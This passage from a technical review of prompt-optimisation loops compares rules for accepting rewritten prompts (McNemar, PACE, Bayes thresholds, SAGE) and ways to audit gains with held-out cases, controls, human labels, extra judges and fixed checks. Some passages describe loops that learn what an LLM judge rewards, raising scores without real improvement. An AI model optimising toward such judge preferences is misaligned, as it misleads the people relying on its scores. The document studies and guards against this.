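The usual tests run the incumbent and the candidate on the same cases and count only those where the results differ, since the rest don't help to tell the two versions apart. On a task with exact answers, a *win* is a case that the candidate gets right and the incumbent gets wrong, and a *loss* is the reverse. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses on $n$ cases, the measured gain is $(w-\ell)/n$. For example, four wins and two losses on 16 cases make a gain of 12.5 percentage points, so greedy acceptance would commit the candidate.

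If the two versions are equally good, each differing case is as likely to be a win as a loss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of getting at least $w$ wins in $w+\ell$ differing cases at these even odds, and it accepts the candidate only if that probability is below a chosen level, usually 5%. Four wins and two losses fail, because the probability of four or more wins in six cases is 34%. Five wins without a loss pass, at 3.1%, and so do seven wins and one loss, at 3.5%.

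Where no exact answer exists, a judge can compare the drafts that the two versions produce for each request, and the version with the preferred draft wins that request. Wu and colleagues, whose Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) tunes prompts to a judge, picked the best of 50 prompts both by direct comparison and by having the judge score each prompt's answers from 1 to 5. Across two judges and four sets of questions, direct comparison found the better prompt in seven of the eight combinations.

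A test also rejects many good rewrites. Suppose a rewrite is 0.3 points better than the assistant's current rules. With the variances used earlier, its drafts will outscore those from the current rules on about 57% of requests. On 16 requests without ties, the McNemar test requires 12 wins, which the rewrite achieves only 12% of the time. Greedy acceptance would adopt it 77% of the time. A rewrite with no real benefit passes the test 4% of the time.

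### A test that bets on the candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half the current wealth on the candidate in each case where the candidate's and incumbent's results differ. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

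Seven straight wins bring the wealth to $1.5^7 = 17.1$, which is not enough, but eight are enough because they bring it to 25.6. One early loss raises the number of wins needed to 10, and three raise it to 13.

The threshold is $1/0.05 = 20$ because the test uses the 5% level. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses, so the average multiplier is at most $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$ and the wealth cannot grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 therefore ends with at most 1 on average, which means the wealth can reach 20 in at most one test out of 20. This bound is called Ville's inequality.

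This guarantee holds however often the assistant checks the wealth, so the assistant can stop after any case. The McNemar test doesn't allow this. If the assistant ran that test after every differing case and committed at the first pass, a worthless candidate would have a 5.1% chance of passing within the first eight differing cases, and the chance would keep growing with more cases.

PACE always bets half its wealth, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Three wins and two losses multiply the wealth by $1.5^3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.84$, so the wealth tends to shrink when a candidate wins 60% of the differing cases, even though that candidate is better. It tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63%. Even with unlimited cases, PACE would commit the 60% candidate slightly less than half the time. If it bet a fifth of its wealth, it would detect the improvement reliably, but typically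 only after about 150 differing cases. On the assistant's 16 requests, PACE would accept the rewrite that is 0.3 points better only 6% of the time.

### When the 5% limit holds

The limit applies to a single candidate that is fixed before the test and tested on cases nobody has used to write it or to choose the incumbent. ZayxShawn claims the limit for single decisions, not for whole runs. If a loop tests one worthless candidate in each of 20 rounds, with a 5% chance of accepting each, it will make one false commit on average.

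Choosing the best of several candidates before testing raises the chance of a false pass within a round. If the assistant writes four worthless rewrites and tests only the one that did best, a false pass is about as likely as if it had tested all four, which is up to 19% with independent errors. Raising PACE's threshold from 20 to 80 would bring that limit back to 5%, but a candidate would need 11 straight wins to pass.

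Reusing cases can make a rewrite either harder or easier to accept. Lock-in can make the test stricter than it appears, because an incumbent that scored well by luck is hard to beat. But if the rewriting model has seen the incumbent's failures on the same cases, it may write a rule that fixes only those failures, and the candidate then wins on those cases without being better overall. ZayxShawn reuses cases in every round and treats the effect as something to measure rather than something the theory covers.

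When the judge is a model, the guarantee applies to the judge's preferences. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good letters 75% of the time, PACE will almost certainly commit a rewrite that makes letters longer but no better, given enough requests.

### Experiments with PACE

ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K's school maths problems, which have exact answers. Another model proposed one edit to the prompt in each round, and the loop reused the same 40 selection cases throughout. ZayxShawn checked each commit on 120 separate cases. A commit counted as false if accuracy on those cases did not rise, and as harmful if accuracy fell.

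In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained an instruction that badly lowered accuracy, so the rewriting model could make one large, real improvement by removing it. The table gives averages over five runs, with the accuracy gain in percentage points.

| Model | Acceptance rule | Commits per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
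| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

PACE accepted the real improvement every time and no other change. This did not affect the smaller model's final accuracy. With the larger model, PACE's average gain was 20 points higher than that of the greedy runs, but the greedy runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 30 points) that five runs are too few to establish a difference. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. A paired test with a fixed number of cases made equally good decisions, so the benefit came from requiring evidence rather than from PACE's use of a betting-based test.

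Any test is likely to detect an improvement of 57 or 74 points. PACE accepts a candidate only if it leads by at least eight cases, or 20 points on a set of 40. ZayxShawn also planted a milder instruction, and removing it raised the score by about 18 points. In that test, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained the full 18, although 17% of its commits were harmful.

In another set of runs, three per model, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers, so scores on the same cases varied between attempts. Greedy acceptance made an average of 13 to 21 commits per run, depending on the model, and 72% to 100% of them were false. PACE made at most one commit in three runs. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 1.5B model lost 3.1, with wide variation between runs, and the 3B model lost nothing even though all its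 commits were false. Many of the false commits were probably harmless, since an edit with no effect also counts as false.

### Confirming on other cases, or using a prior

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with the McNemar test and two other rules. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and commits it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. In the first round, the second half played no part in the choice, so the winner's luck on the first half does not carry over. But each half is small. For the writing assistant, choosing the best of four rewrites on eight requests instead of 16 lowers the expected real gain from 0.22 points to 0.18. The confirmation then rejects some good rewrites and still passes a worthless one about half the time.

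Hu and Tang's other rule takes into account how good rewrites usually are. Let $\mu$ be the average true effect of a rewrite, with $s$ again the spread of the true effects and $e$ that of the errors. If these quantities are known, the errors are independent, and errors and effects are normally distributed, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain pulls its measured gain $G$ toward $\mu$, much as shrinkage does for the scores of single rules:

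$$\text{estimated gain} = \mu + h\,(G-\mu), \qquad h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

The estimate is positive when $G$ exceeds $\mu - \mu/h$, so the assistant should commit the candidate if

$$G > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

This is the *Bayes threshold*. Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is right only if the average rewrite has no effect. If the average rewrite does harm, the Bayes threshold rises with the noise. A significance test at the 5% level requires a measured gain of about $1.645\,e$, regardless of how rewrites usually turn out. The table compares the two thresholds in percentage points. The values of $\mu$ and $s$ in the last two rows come from Hu and Tang's trial runs with the 1.5B model on TREC, their question-sorting task. An $e$ of 8 is plausible for 16 cases.

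| Rewrites | $\mu$ | $s$ | $e$ | Bayes threshold | 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harmful, small selection set | −2 | 3 | 8 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Slightly harmful, large selection set | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| TREC, first round | 5.6 | 8.6 | 8 | −4.8 | 13.2 |
| TREC, later rounds | −9.4 | 7.1 | 8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

The two thresholds are nearly equal in the later TREC rounds but far apart in the first, because almost any rewrite of the one-sentence starting instruction was an improvement. In that round, a candidate that measured 3 points worse than the incumbent was still probably better, but the significance test would have rejected any candidate that measured less than 13 points better.

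The threshold can also help the writing assistant once its rules are good. In the earlier example, rewrites lowered quality by 0.3 points on average, and the 28% accepted under greedy acceptance still lowered it by 0.08. Only about 5% of the rewrites would pass the Bayes threshold of 0.55 points, and those would improve quality by 0.07 points on average.

$\mu$ and $s$ are hard to estimate. Hu and Tang took them from separate runs that scored every candidate on 600 extra cases, and used a version of the formula that allows for error shared by all candidates. They also tried estimating both from the loop's own history. In an early trial, the estimate of $s$ fell to zero while the estimate of $\mu$ was still positive from the first rounds. The rule then counted every rewrite as an improvement and committed some that had scored below the incumbent. The instructions gained as much as 18.4 points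 during the run but ended only 5.8 points above the start. Hu and Tang then required the measured gain to be positive, but the self-estimating rule still finished 6.2 points below greedy acceptance in three later TREC runs with 64 cases.

### Whole runs under each rule

Hu and Tang's main comparison comes from the study whose hypotheses they wrote down in advance. It used eight runs per rule and setting. They took $\mu$ and $s$ for the Bayes rule from the separate runs. The table shows the final held-out gain in percentage points, with the result for 16 cases before the slash and the result for 64 after it.

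| Task and model | Greedy | McNemar, 5% | Select-then-confirm | Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 / 18.5 | 6.3 / 14.6 | 15.8 / 17.7 | 12.4 / 20.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 / 19.8 | 1.8 / 13.6 | 7.6 / 15.9 | 11.5 / 15.8 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 / 0.0 | 0.0 / −0.2 | −2.3 / −1.1 | 0.5 / −1.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 / −1.1 | 0.0 / 2.7 | 1.1 / 1.9 | −4.3 / −1.9 |

None of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 cases, the Bayes rule finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance across the four settings (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The Bayes rule did significantly worse on GSM8K, where its $\mu$ and $s$ came from a single trial run.

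The McNemar test prevented most of the gain on TREC, 7.4 of 13.7 points with the small model and 12.3 of 14.0 with the larger one. In the trial runs, the first rewrites on TREC improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points on average. But the smallest lead that passes the test is five wins without a loss, or 31 points on 16 cases. In all 32 runs with 16 cases, the test allowed only three commits, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance made 69 commits, 19 of them harmful, but on TREC the others more than made up for the harm.

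The McNemar test made the loop's own score more accurate. With 16 cases, the final version's score was inflated by 0 to 9 points under the test, compared with 13 to 20 under greedy acceptance. This is mostly because the loop rarely changed its instructions under the test, so it had fewer chances to select a version that scored well by luck.

The rules performed better when Hu and Tang tested one decision at a time. They took candidates from earlier runs, drew fresh cases for each decision and averaged the effect on held-out accuracy. With 16 cases, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision. The McNemar test at 5% raised it by 0.06 points, PACE by 0.02 and the Bayes rule by 0.28. Always making the best possible choice would have raised it by 1.40. The rules avoided losses mainly by committing less often. The Bayes rule committed a candidate in 8% of decisions and greedy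 acceptance in 44%, and more than half of the commits were harmful under both. The Bayes rule lost its advantage over the McNemar test when its $\mu$ and $s$ came from a different task.

This benefit probably disappeared over whole runs for two reasons. First, lock-in on a reused selection set may already block some harmful rewrites, leaving fewer for a stricter acceptance rule to prevent. Second, gains come unevenly across rounds. On TREC, the first round alone brought 38% to 54% of a greedy loop's final gain with these models, and an acceptance rule suited to the harmful later rounds can lose much of that early gain.

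### Why the studies reach different conclusions

ZayxShawn agrees with Hu and Tang that greedy acceptance makes many bad commits. They disagree mainly about whether preventing these commits improves the final result, and ZayxShawn's own evidence that it improves accuracy is limited. PACE matched greedy acceptance on the 1.5B model with the large planted gain and did worse when the gain was smaller. PACE's clearest advantage was on the smallest model, when no real gain was available.

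Several design differences could explain the rest. ZayxShawn planted one very large improvement, which a strict test can detect on 40 cases. The gains on TREC came in smaller steps, which a strict test on 16 cases mostly rejects. ZayxShawn's loop also tested one candidate per round rather than the best of four.

Sampling probably matters too. Hu and Tang turned it off and stored each version's answers, which made lock-in possible. If ZayxShawn's loop rescored the incumbent each round, which seems likely, the incumbent's score varied by chance and any rewrite had a new chance to beat it. On GSM8K with the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance made about 15 commits per run in ZayxShawn's no-gain setting and only two in Hu and Tang's 16-case runs. The writing assistant's drafts and judge scores also vary randomly, so if it rescores its incumbent every round, it is closer to ZayxShawn's setting.

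Nobody has yet compared the published form of PACE with greedy acceptance over whole runs of Hu and Tang's loops. Hu and Tang used it only for single decisions. In exploratory whole runs, with three runs per setting, they instead tried a betting test that adjusts its bet to the results so far. With 16 cases, this test never accepted a change. With 64 cases on TREC, it gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model and 5.9 with the 7B model, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8 and 15.4.

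A newer study, *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports a consistent advantage for testing in agents that keep their working instructions in a "skill document" and edit it. Its rule counts each loss as heavily as $\lambda$ wins, so wins and losses balance when wins make up a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the cases where the results differ. An exact test checks whether the candidate's share of wins is reliably higher than that. If $\lambda$ is 2, the balance point is two-thirds, and eight wins without a loss pass at the 5% level but five do not. A candidate at the balance point would win eight out of eight only 3.9% of the time. The rule also rejects an edit that breaks more than a set fraction of the cases the agent already solves.

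Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance on four current open models and five benchmarks, giving both rules the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. SAGE's final score was higher in all 20 combinations. On the maths benchmark LiveMath, it raised one score from 34.15% to 48.78%. These percentages match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may be six problems. Still, a higher score in every combination would be unlikely if the choice of rule made no difference.

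SAGE may have done better because Wang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, the significance level and the limit on broken cases, using data separate from the test set. One choice of these settings reproduces greedy acceptance. SAGE can therefore be lenient where most edits help and strict where most do harm, in line with the Bayes threshold, while the McNemar test that lost so much on TREC was fixed at 5%. Hu and Tang found that adjusting the McNemar test's level helped in single decisions, but they did not try the adjusted test over whole runs.

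Penalising a rewrite for the cases it makes worse is useful when, for example, a rule that improves most of an office's letters might spoil the condolence letters. It is less suitable when outputs vary by chance. As many as 9.8% of GSM8K answers changed between Hu and Tang's repeated runs. If half of those changed from right to wrong, an exact copy of the instruction would appear to break about 8% of the problems it had solved, and would fail a 5% limit on such losses.

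### More evaluations for close candidates

Acceptance rules work with a given number of cases. Other methods divide a fixed number of evaluations unevenly among the candidates, so that clearly bad ones get few. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of candidate as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The aim is to find the best machine in a limited number of plays.

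One method used in TRIPLE is sequential halving. Suppose the assistant has 30 candidate prompts and can run 150 evaluations. Dividing them equally would give each prompt five. Sequential halving runs 30 evaluations in each of five phases and drops the worse half of the prompts after each phase. All 30 prompts get one evaluation, the best 15 get two more each, the remaining eight get about four, the remaining four get seven or eight, and the last two get 15 each. The early phases will drop some good prompts by bad luck, but the closest decision, between the last two, gets the most evaluations per prompt.

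Shi and colleagues tried this on 12 tasks with scored answers, with 20 runs each. With both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the prompts chosen by sequential halving were on average 15% more accurate than those chosen by equal treatment, a relative gain that would raise an accuracy of 60% to 69%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 evaluations per prompt all the methods performed about equally well. The models are old, but the reason sequential halving needs fewer evaluations does not depend on the model.

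Hu and Tang tested how to split 256 evaluations per round between the number of candidates and the number of cases per candidate. No split, from 16 candidates with 16 cases each to one candidate with 256 cases, was clearly best, although the trial was small. Uneven allocation doesn't remove the winner's curse.

PDO applies a similar idea when a judge compares prompts directly. It records how often each prompt has beaten each other prompt and uses this to estimate a range of plausible win rates for every pair. The range is wide for pairs that have seldom been compared. To choose the next comparison, PDO sets aside prompts that too many others have clearly beaten. It then draws a random value from the plausible range for each remaining pair and picks the prompt that beats the most others in this draw. For the opponent, it makes a fresh draw and picks the prompt that looks most likely to beat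 the first, leaving out those the first has already clearly beaten. Most comparisons therefore involve strong prompts whose order is still uncertain.

Wu and colleagues compared PDO with choosing pairs at random on four sets of open questions, using 50 comparisons per round. After 15 rounds, PDO's leading prompt scored between 0.04 and 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale. On three of the four sets, PDO's score after five rounds was within 0.01 points of random pairing's score after 15, or above it. The judge that guided the search also assigned these scores, so the comparison mostly shows how quickly each method found prompts that this judge scores highly.

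Tasks with exact answers show how much the judge limits the result. Wu and colleagues gave PDO 20 prompts of known accuracy and replaced the judge with one that always preferred the more accurate prompt. PDO then found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the Llama judge, it settled on about the second-best prompt for tracking swapped objects and on the second- or third-best for spotting liars. On the geometry task, where this judge was often wrong, PDO's leading prompt ranked between sixth and eighth no matter how many rounds it ran. A simpler method that compares two prompts at a time and immediately drops the loser reached 65.0% accuracy on that task, while PDO reached 59.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, PDO overtook the simpler method.

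## Held-out audits, human labels and fixed checks

If an acceptance test's scores come from overused cases or a judge with odd preferences, even a strict test will approve the wrong rewrites. To find out whether its rules have improved, the writing assistant's office needs evidence that was not used in the search. Several safeguards supply such evidence, but each detects only some kinds of error.

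| Safeguard | Can detect | Does not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unused cases | Luck in the cases used for selection | The judge's preferences |
| An unchanged system as a control | Changes caused by random drafts and scores | Luck in the cases, the judge's preferences |
| Human labels | The judge's preferences | Mistakes in the labels |
| Other judges | Preferences peculiar to one judge | Preferences that the judges share |
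| Fixed checks | Broken formats, forbidden edits, some copied answers | Anything nobody wrote a check for |

### Scoring two versions on unused cases

The simplest audit is to set some cases aside before the loop starts, and later score both the original rules and the current ones on them. The difference in scores is an estimate of the real gain. Because the loop never used these cases to choose anything, chance is as likely to make the gain look too small as too large.

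Hu and Tang tested this audit on 151 runs with 16 selection cases, all on tasks with exact answers. They took the version in use after 19 rounds, estimated its gain in several ways, and compared each estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out cases. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Both error columns are in percentage points.

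| Estimate of the gain | Extra outputs to score | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own scores, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 cases | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 32 cases | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit on 64 cases | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 cases | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Subtracting the average bias from every loop's report would still leave a typical error of about 11 points, because the overstatement varies so much between runs. Shrinking each winner's lead by the loop's own estimate of its noise did no better. It removed too much of the gain on TREC, where the first improvements were large and real, and too little on the other two tasks.

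The 64-case audit adds little scoring, because a 16-case loop already scores up to 1,280 outputs to compare its candidates. The audit is most useful when the selection set is small. With 256 selection cases, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a 64-case audit of the same runs.

An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in the 16-case runs, which was 6.2. The reason is that two versions of an instruction give different results on many cases, and each such case counts as a full win or loss. If the results differ on a share $q$ of the cases and the gain is small, an audit on $n$ cases has a standard error of about

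$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

The errors in the table fit a $q$ of about 0.17, which gives an error of 5.2 points for 64 cases. The rest of the 5.7-point error comes from the 300 cases used as the standard. The audit needs about 270 cases for a gain of 5 points to reach two standard errors, and about 750 for a gain of 3 points. If the versions differ on only 3% of cases, the low end of what Hu and Tang observed, about 130 cases are enough for the 3-point gain. With the variances used earlier, the assistant would need about 220 unused requests to confirm the 0.22 points that the best of four rewrites really adds.

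An office's letters are also often similar, so a reminder in the audit may be almost the same as one in the selection set. Even in a public dataset, Hu and Tang found 12 held-out questions that also appeared word for word among the cases available to the loops. Removing them did not change the main results, but an office with a dozen standard letters could have a much larger overlap. It should keep near-copies on the same side of the split.

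The audit also loses its value if its results guide the search. An office that audits every round and returns to earlier rules whenever the audit score drops is using the audit as a second selection set. Wahi's system limits this risk by never showing held-out cases to the models that write the rules. It uses only the overall pass rate on those cases, and warns if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones.

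Most of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few for this warning to be reliable. A rewrite that fixes a tenth of all cases and breaks none would leave the results on a set of six unchanged 53% of the time, which would trigger the warning. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out rise is a net gain of only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement generalises.

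### Choosing from a frozen shortlist

Suppose the office has several finished versions of its rules and wants both to choose among them and to know how good the choice is. If it picks the version with the best audit score and reports that score, the winner's curse returns. SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, keeps the two steps apart:

1. Stop the search and freeze a shortlist of versions.
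2. Take a pool of cases that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every version on the scoring half, and give better versions more weight.
4. Average the versions' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

If version $k$ scores $s_k$ on the scoring half, its weight is

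$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the leading version. The weights act as probabilities, so the result estimates the quality of a system that picks a version at random with those odds. To get a confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each case contributed to the result, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It then reweights the cases at random 2,000 times and measures how much the result varies. None of this requires running the search again.

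The mathematical guarantee for the intervals requires a fixed shortlist that is independent of the pool, a large pool, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. The pool must be large because the proof lets its size grow while the numbers of versions and splits stay the same. A rule that always picks the top-scoring version can switch versions because of a single case, and in simulations with near-ties, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

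The guarantee covers only the shortlist produced by one search, not what another run of the same search would have found. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. An assistant that rewrites its rules every week would have to freeze its candidates and find new cases for each such interval.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with exact answers, using 11 open models, two search methods and four budgets. On average, the top version's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's own estimates were within 0.2 points of it. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference is close to the average quality of the shortlist, whereas an office would normally use the best version. The reference is close to the average because the experiments set $\tau$ to 1 and measured accuracy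 as a fraction, which gives versions with accuracies of 40% and 30% weights of 52.5% and 47.5%.

A fairer comparison is between each method's estimate and the fresh-data performance of the version or mixture that method would use. By that standard, reporting the top score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 combinations. The separate pool is probably the main reason both were accurate. With a frozen shortlist and enough unused cases, picking the winner inflated its score only slightly, so SIREN had little to correct.

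### Running an unchanged system

A rewriting loop can have a control, like the untreated group in a medical trial. Someone runs an unchanged system through the same evaluation and measures how much it seems to change.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions. Before any self-training, they gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice, with sampling turned off. Six problems changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. If the model had been trained between the two tests, these changes would have looked as if training had made it forget more than it learned. Self-training changes a model's weights rather than written rules, but before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness in both cases.

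Most of the changes came from how the server grouped requests, which also affected Hu and Tang's GSM8K runs. In a separate test, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when the server received 64 requests at a time, compared with four when it received them one by one. To reduce this noise, Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem. They counted a problem the model had failed as learned only if the model's success rate on it reached 59%, and a solved problem as lost only if the rate fell below 41%. The same untrained model then showed no gains and one loss.

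Running the control once may not be enough, as Xu and colleagues found with a measure of newly acquired ability. The measure counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. In one comparison between evaluations of the untrained model, 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems counted as acquired. Requiring two successes would have excluded all seven, because each was solved exactly once, but 5.8% of previously unsolved problems still passed this stricter requirement when 11 evaluations of the untrained model were compared with one another. With only four evaluations, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it became stable at nine. These evaluations required no extra testing, because every experiment had begun by testing the untrained model.

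The control also helped to confirm real changes. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, the model failed 88 problems it had previously solved after one self-training method and 106 after another. The unchanged model typically failed eight such problems. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses, so an office should check results for each type of letter as well as the average.

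For the writing assistant, the control is an exact copy of the current rules, entered as a candidate. If the assistant writes and scores new drafts for the same 16 requests, the copy has a 23% chance of scoring at least 0.3 points higher than the original. The best of four copies will score an average of 0.29 points higher.

Subtracting that 0.29 from every reported gain would be wrong. The best of four real rewrites appears to gain 0.43 points and actually gains 0.22, but the subtraction would leave only 0.14. It removes too much because the winner's lead among four identical copies is all luck, while some of the lead is real when the candidates differ in quality.

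The copy and the original receive the same requests, so this control does not detect luck in the choice of requests. It also shows no change if the loop reuses stored outputs and scores, as Hu and Tang's loops did.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

To find a preference in the judge, someone has to rate outputs without relying on the judge. People cannot rate every letter, but they can rate a random sample and use those ratings to statistically correct the judge's average for the rest.

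Suppose the judge marks 400 letters as good or bad and passes 70% of them. The office manager and the judge both mark another 100 letters of the same kind. The manager finds 60 good letters, of which the judge passes 54, and 40 bad ones, of which the judge passes 16. The judge therefore passes 70% of these 100 letters, compared with the manager's 60%.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the average difference between the labels and the judge's verdicts:

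$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{judge's verdict)}$$

Here this gives 70% − 10% = 60%. The same sum works for scores from 1 to 10.

*Misclassification correction* instead models how often the judge is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes $q_1$ for the share of good outputs that the judge passes and $q_0$ for the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of the outputs is good, the judge's pass rate is

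$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) \quad\text{and so}\quad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 54/60 = 0.9 and $q_0$ is 24/40 = 0.6, so $\theta$ is 0.3/0.5, or 60% again.

The two methods agree here, but the simple difference correction is more precise. Its standard error is 5.1 points, compared with 9.0 points for the misclassification formula, which divides by 0.5 and so doubles any error in the numerator. Both are less precise than using the 100 human labels alone, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points.

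*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a formula for a refined version, which first replaces each verdict with the average human label for outputs that received that verdict. In the example, people approved 77% of the letters the judge passed and 20% of those it failed. Using these figures for the 400 letters, and then correcting as before, lowers the standard error to 4.3 points, which makes the judge's 400 verdicts worth about 27 extra human labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score. At that ratio, 400 verdicts cost as much as 25 labels, so a judge this inaccurate would barely pay for itself.

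A more accurate judge would save more. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports that prediction-powered corrections are often, though not always, more reliable than misclassification correction for the same number of labels. The misclassification formula divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is zero if the judge is no better than guessing.

### Why the labels go out of date

All these corrections assume that the labelled letters resemble the ones now under test. A loop is designed to change its outputs, so old labels can mislead. The table shows three possible outcomes when the office rewrites its rules and corrects the new results with the manager's old labels. Standard errors are left out.

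| What the new rules did | Really good | Judge passes | Difference correction, old labels | Misclassification correction, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Made more letters good | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Made bad letters more appealing | 60% | 78% | 68% | 76% |

In the second row, the judge's accuracy on good letters and on bad letters is unchanged, but there are more good letters. The misclassification formula corrects for this change, but the difference correction does not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found the same contrast in experiments. When the share of good outputs in the labelled sample did not match the current outputs, misclassification correction had an average bias below 0.7 points, while the bias of a method that converts judge scores directly into expected labels reached 14 points.

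In the third row, the judge now passes 60% of bad letters instead of 40%, perhaps because the new rules add a phrase that raises its scores. Its old error rates no longer apply, so both corrections report an improvement that did not happen. A loop tends to produce this error when it learns what the judge rewards. Only labels for the new letters can reveal the error, and with those labels both corrected estimates would return to 60%.

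The office should therefore label a random sample of letters each time it wants to confirm a gain, ideally with two letters for each request, one written under the old rules and one under the new. It should hide which is which, because a manager who knows may expect the new letters to be better. It should also keep the labels out of the loop, because they become another selection set if the rewriting model reads them or the loop uses them to select rules.

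Human labels can be unreliable too. Shankar and colleagues observed that people change their criteria as they read, and Wahi's system made mistakes when converting reviewers' decisions into labels. Having the manager label a few letters twice, some weeks apart, would show how consistent the manager is.

### Adding more judges

A second judge model is cheaper than a human rater and can reveal some of the first judge's peculiarities. In Han and Kim's comparisons of chatbots, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked several pairs of systems differently, but only the human votes showed which judge was wrong.

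Averaging several judges also reduces error more than asking one judge repeatedly. In Sunkavalli's exam essays, variation between repeated scores accounts for 7.8% of the variance and judges' individual reactions account for 14.3%. With those shares, three scores from one judge leave an error variance of 14.3 + 7.8/3 = 16.9, while one score from each of three judges takes the same number of model calls and leaves (14.3 + 7.8)/3 = 7.4.

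But this calculation includes only the reactions on which the judges differ. If all of them overrate long essays, the shared error looks like a real difference between essays, and adding judges won't average it out. In the earlier example, where judges share half of the variance in appeal, using three judges instead of one raises the share of the winner's lead that is real from 36% to 46%, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 53%.

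It is hard to say how much error real judges share, and Elganayni and colleagues' test with two judges cannot separate shared error from real improvement. Wahi notes that published studies report that judges from different model families err in the same directions, such as by preferring long or polished answers. This suggests that they share a good part of their error. The office could measure this directly by having two judges score letters that people have already labelled and checking whether both overrate the same ones.

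How the system combines the judges may matter too, although taking the lowest of three scores did not help Elganayni and colleagues. Wahi proposes splitting one judge into four roles. An examiner would list the facts without scoring them, an advocate would argue for a high score, a challenger would argue for a low one, and an adjudicator would decide. Certain verified faults would cap the score whatever the advocate said, so a program with a serious memory leak, for example, could get at most 2 out of 5 for robustness. Wahi has not tested the design and warns that debate can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate. If all four roles run on the same model, they are likely to share its blind spots.

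### Checks that a judge cannot override

Ordinary code can prevent some failures that no score would reveal. Wahi's system divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, the teacher, decides whether the edit looks sound. None of them can open files or run tests. A coordinating agent, which can do both, applies an edit only after the edit passes fixed checks and the teacher approves it.

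The fixed checks reject an edit if it

- adds more than one worked example or changes more than two instructions, unless the diagnosis has called for a larger restructuring;
- tells the system to read files, browse or run commands;
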